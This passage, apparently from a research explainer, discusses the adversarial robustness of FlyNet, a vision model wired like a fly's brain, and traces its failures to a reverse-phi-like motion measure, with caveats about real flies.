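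The number of connections does not explain these results. FlyNet and the pruned control have the same number but differ greatly in robustness, and the dense control has five times as many but was no more robust to PGD than the pruned one. The measured wiring is not enough to make a model robust. FlyNet needs about a quarter as many operations as the dense control, but so does the pruned control.

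This comparison isn't enough to conclude that the fly's wiring makes vision fragile. The pruned control has about 2,000 times as many adjustable parameters as FlyNet and received extra training, and either could have made it more robust. The researchers also tested only one trained copy of each model, so part of the difference could be chance.

The evidence that repeated processing (recurrence) improves robustness is mixed. RAFT's robustness to the L2 attack rose from 0.63 with one pass to 0.77 with 12, with no added parameters. But when Garcia-Duran and colleagues trained RAFT on the same film and the same coarse, fly-like input as FlyNet, the number of passes made almost no difference (0.53 and 0.52).

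### From the model to the living fly

The attack on FlyNet resembles the reverse-phi illusion, in which a moving pattern repeatedly switches between light and dark, and flies, monkeys and people perceive motion in the wrong direction. Each time Garcia-Duran and colleagues inverted the contrast of the approaching object, FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision dropped sharply.

They traced both failures to a simple measure of motion. Let Cᵢ be the brightness at one point minus the average brightness of the image, and Cⱼ the same for a neighbouring point further from the centre. The measure averages

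Cᵢ(t − τ) Cⱼ(t) − Cⱼ(t − τ) Cᵢ(t)

over time and over all such pairs, where τ is a short delay. The edge of an approaching object spreads outward, so it reaches the inner point first and makes the result positive. Reverse-phi makes the result negative, and so did the adversarial textures.

To test whether this causes the failure, the researchers designed textures only to lower the measure, without using FlyNet. The estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3 with these textures but stayed above 0.8 with textures designed to raise the measure. The researchers could also alter an adversarial texture to restore the correct answer while leaving it just as different from the training textures, so unfamiliar patterns were not the problem.

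This is the most specific link so far between an adversarial attack and a known weakness of an animal's vision, but it does not show that the textures would fool a fly. FlyNet omits the neurons that detect approaching objects and trigger escape, and a trained artificial network makes the final decision in their place. FlyNet also has no spikes, random noise, chemical modulation or learning from experience, any of which might protect the animal or expose it to other attacks. If a live fly still jumped away from an object painted with one of these textures, the neurons missing from the model would be an obvious possible explanation.
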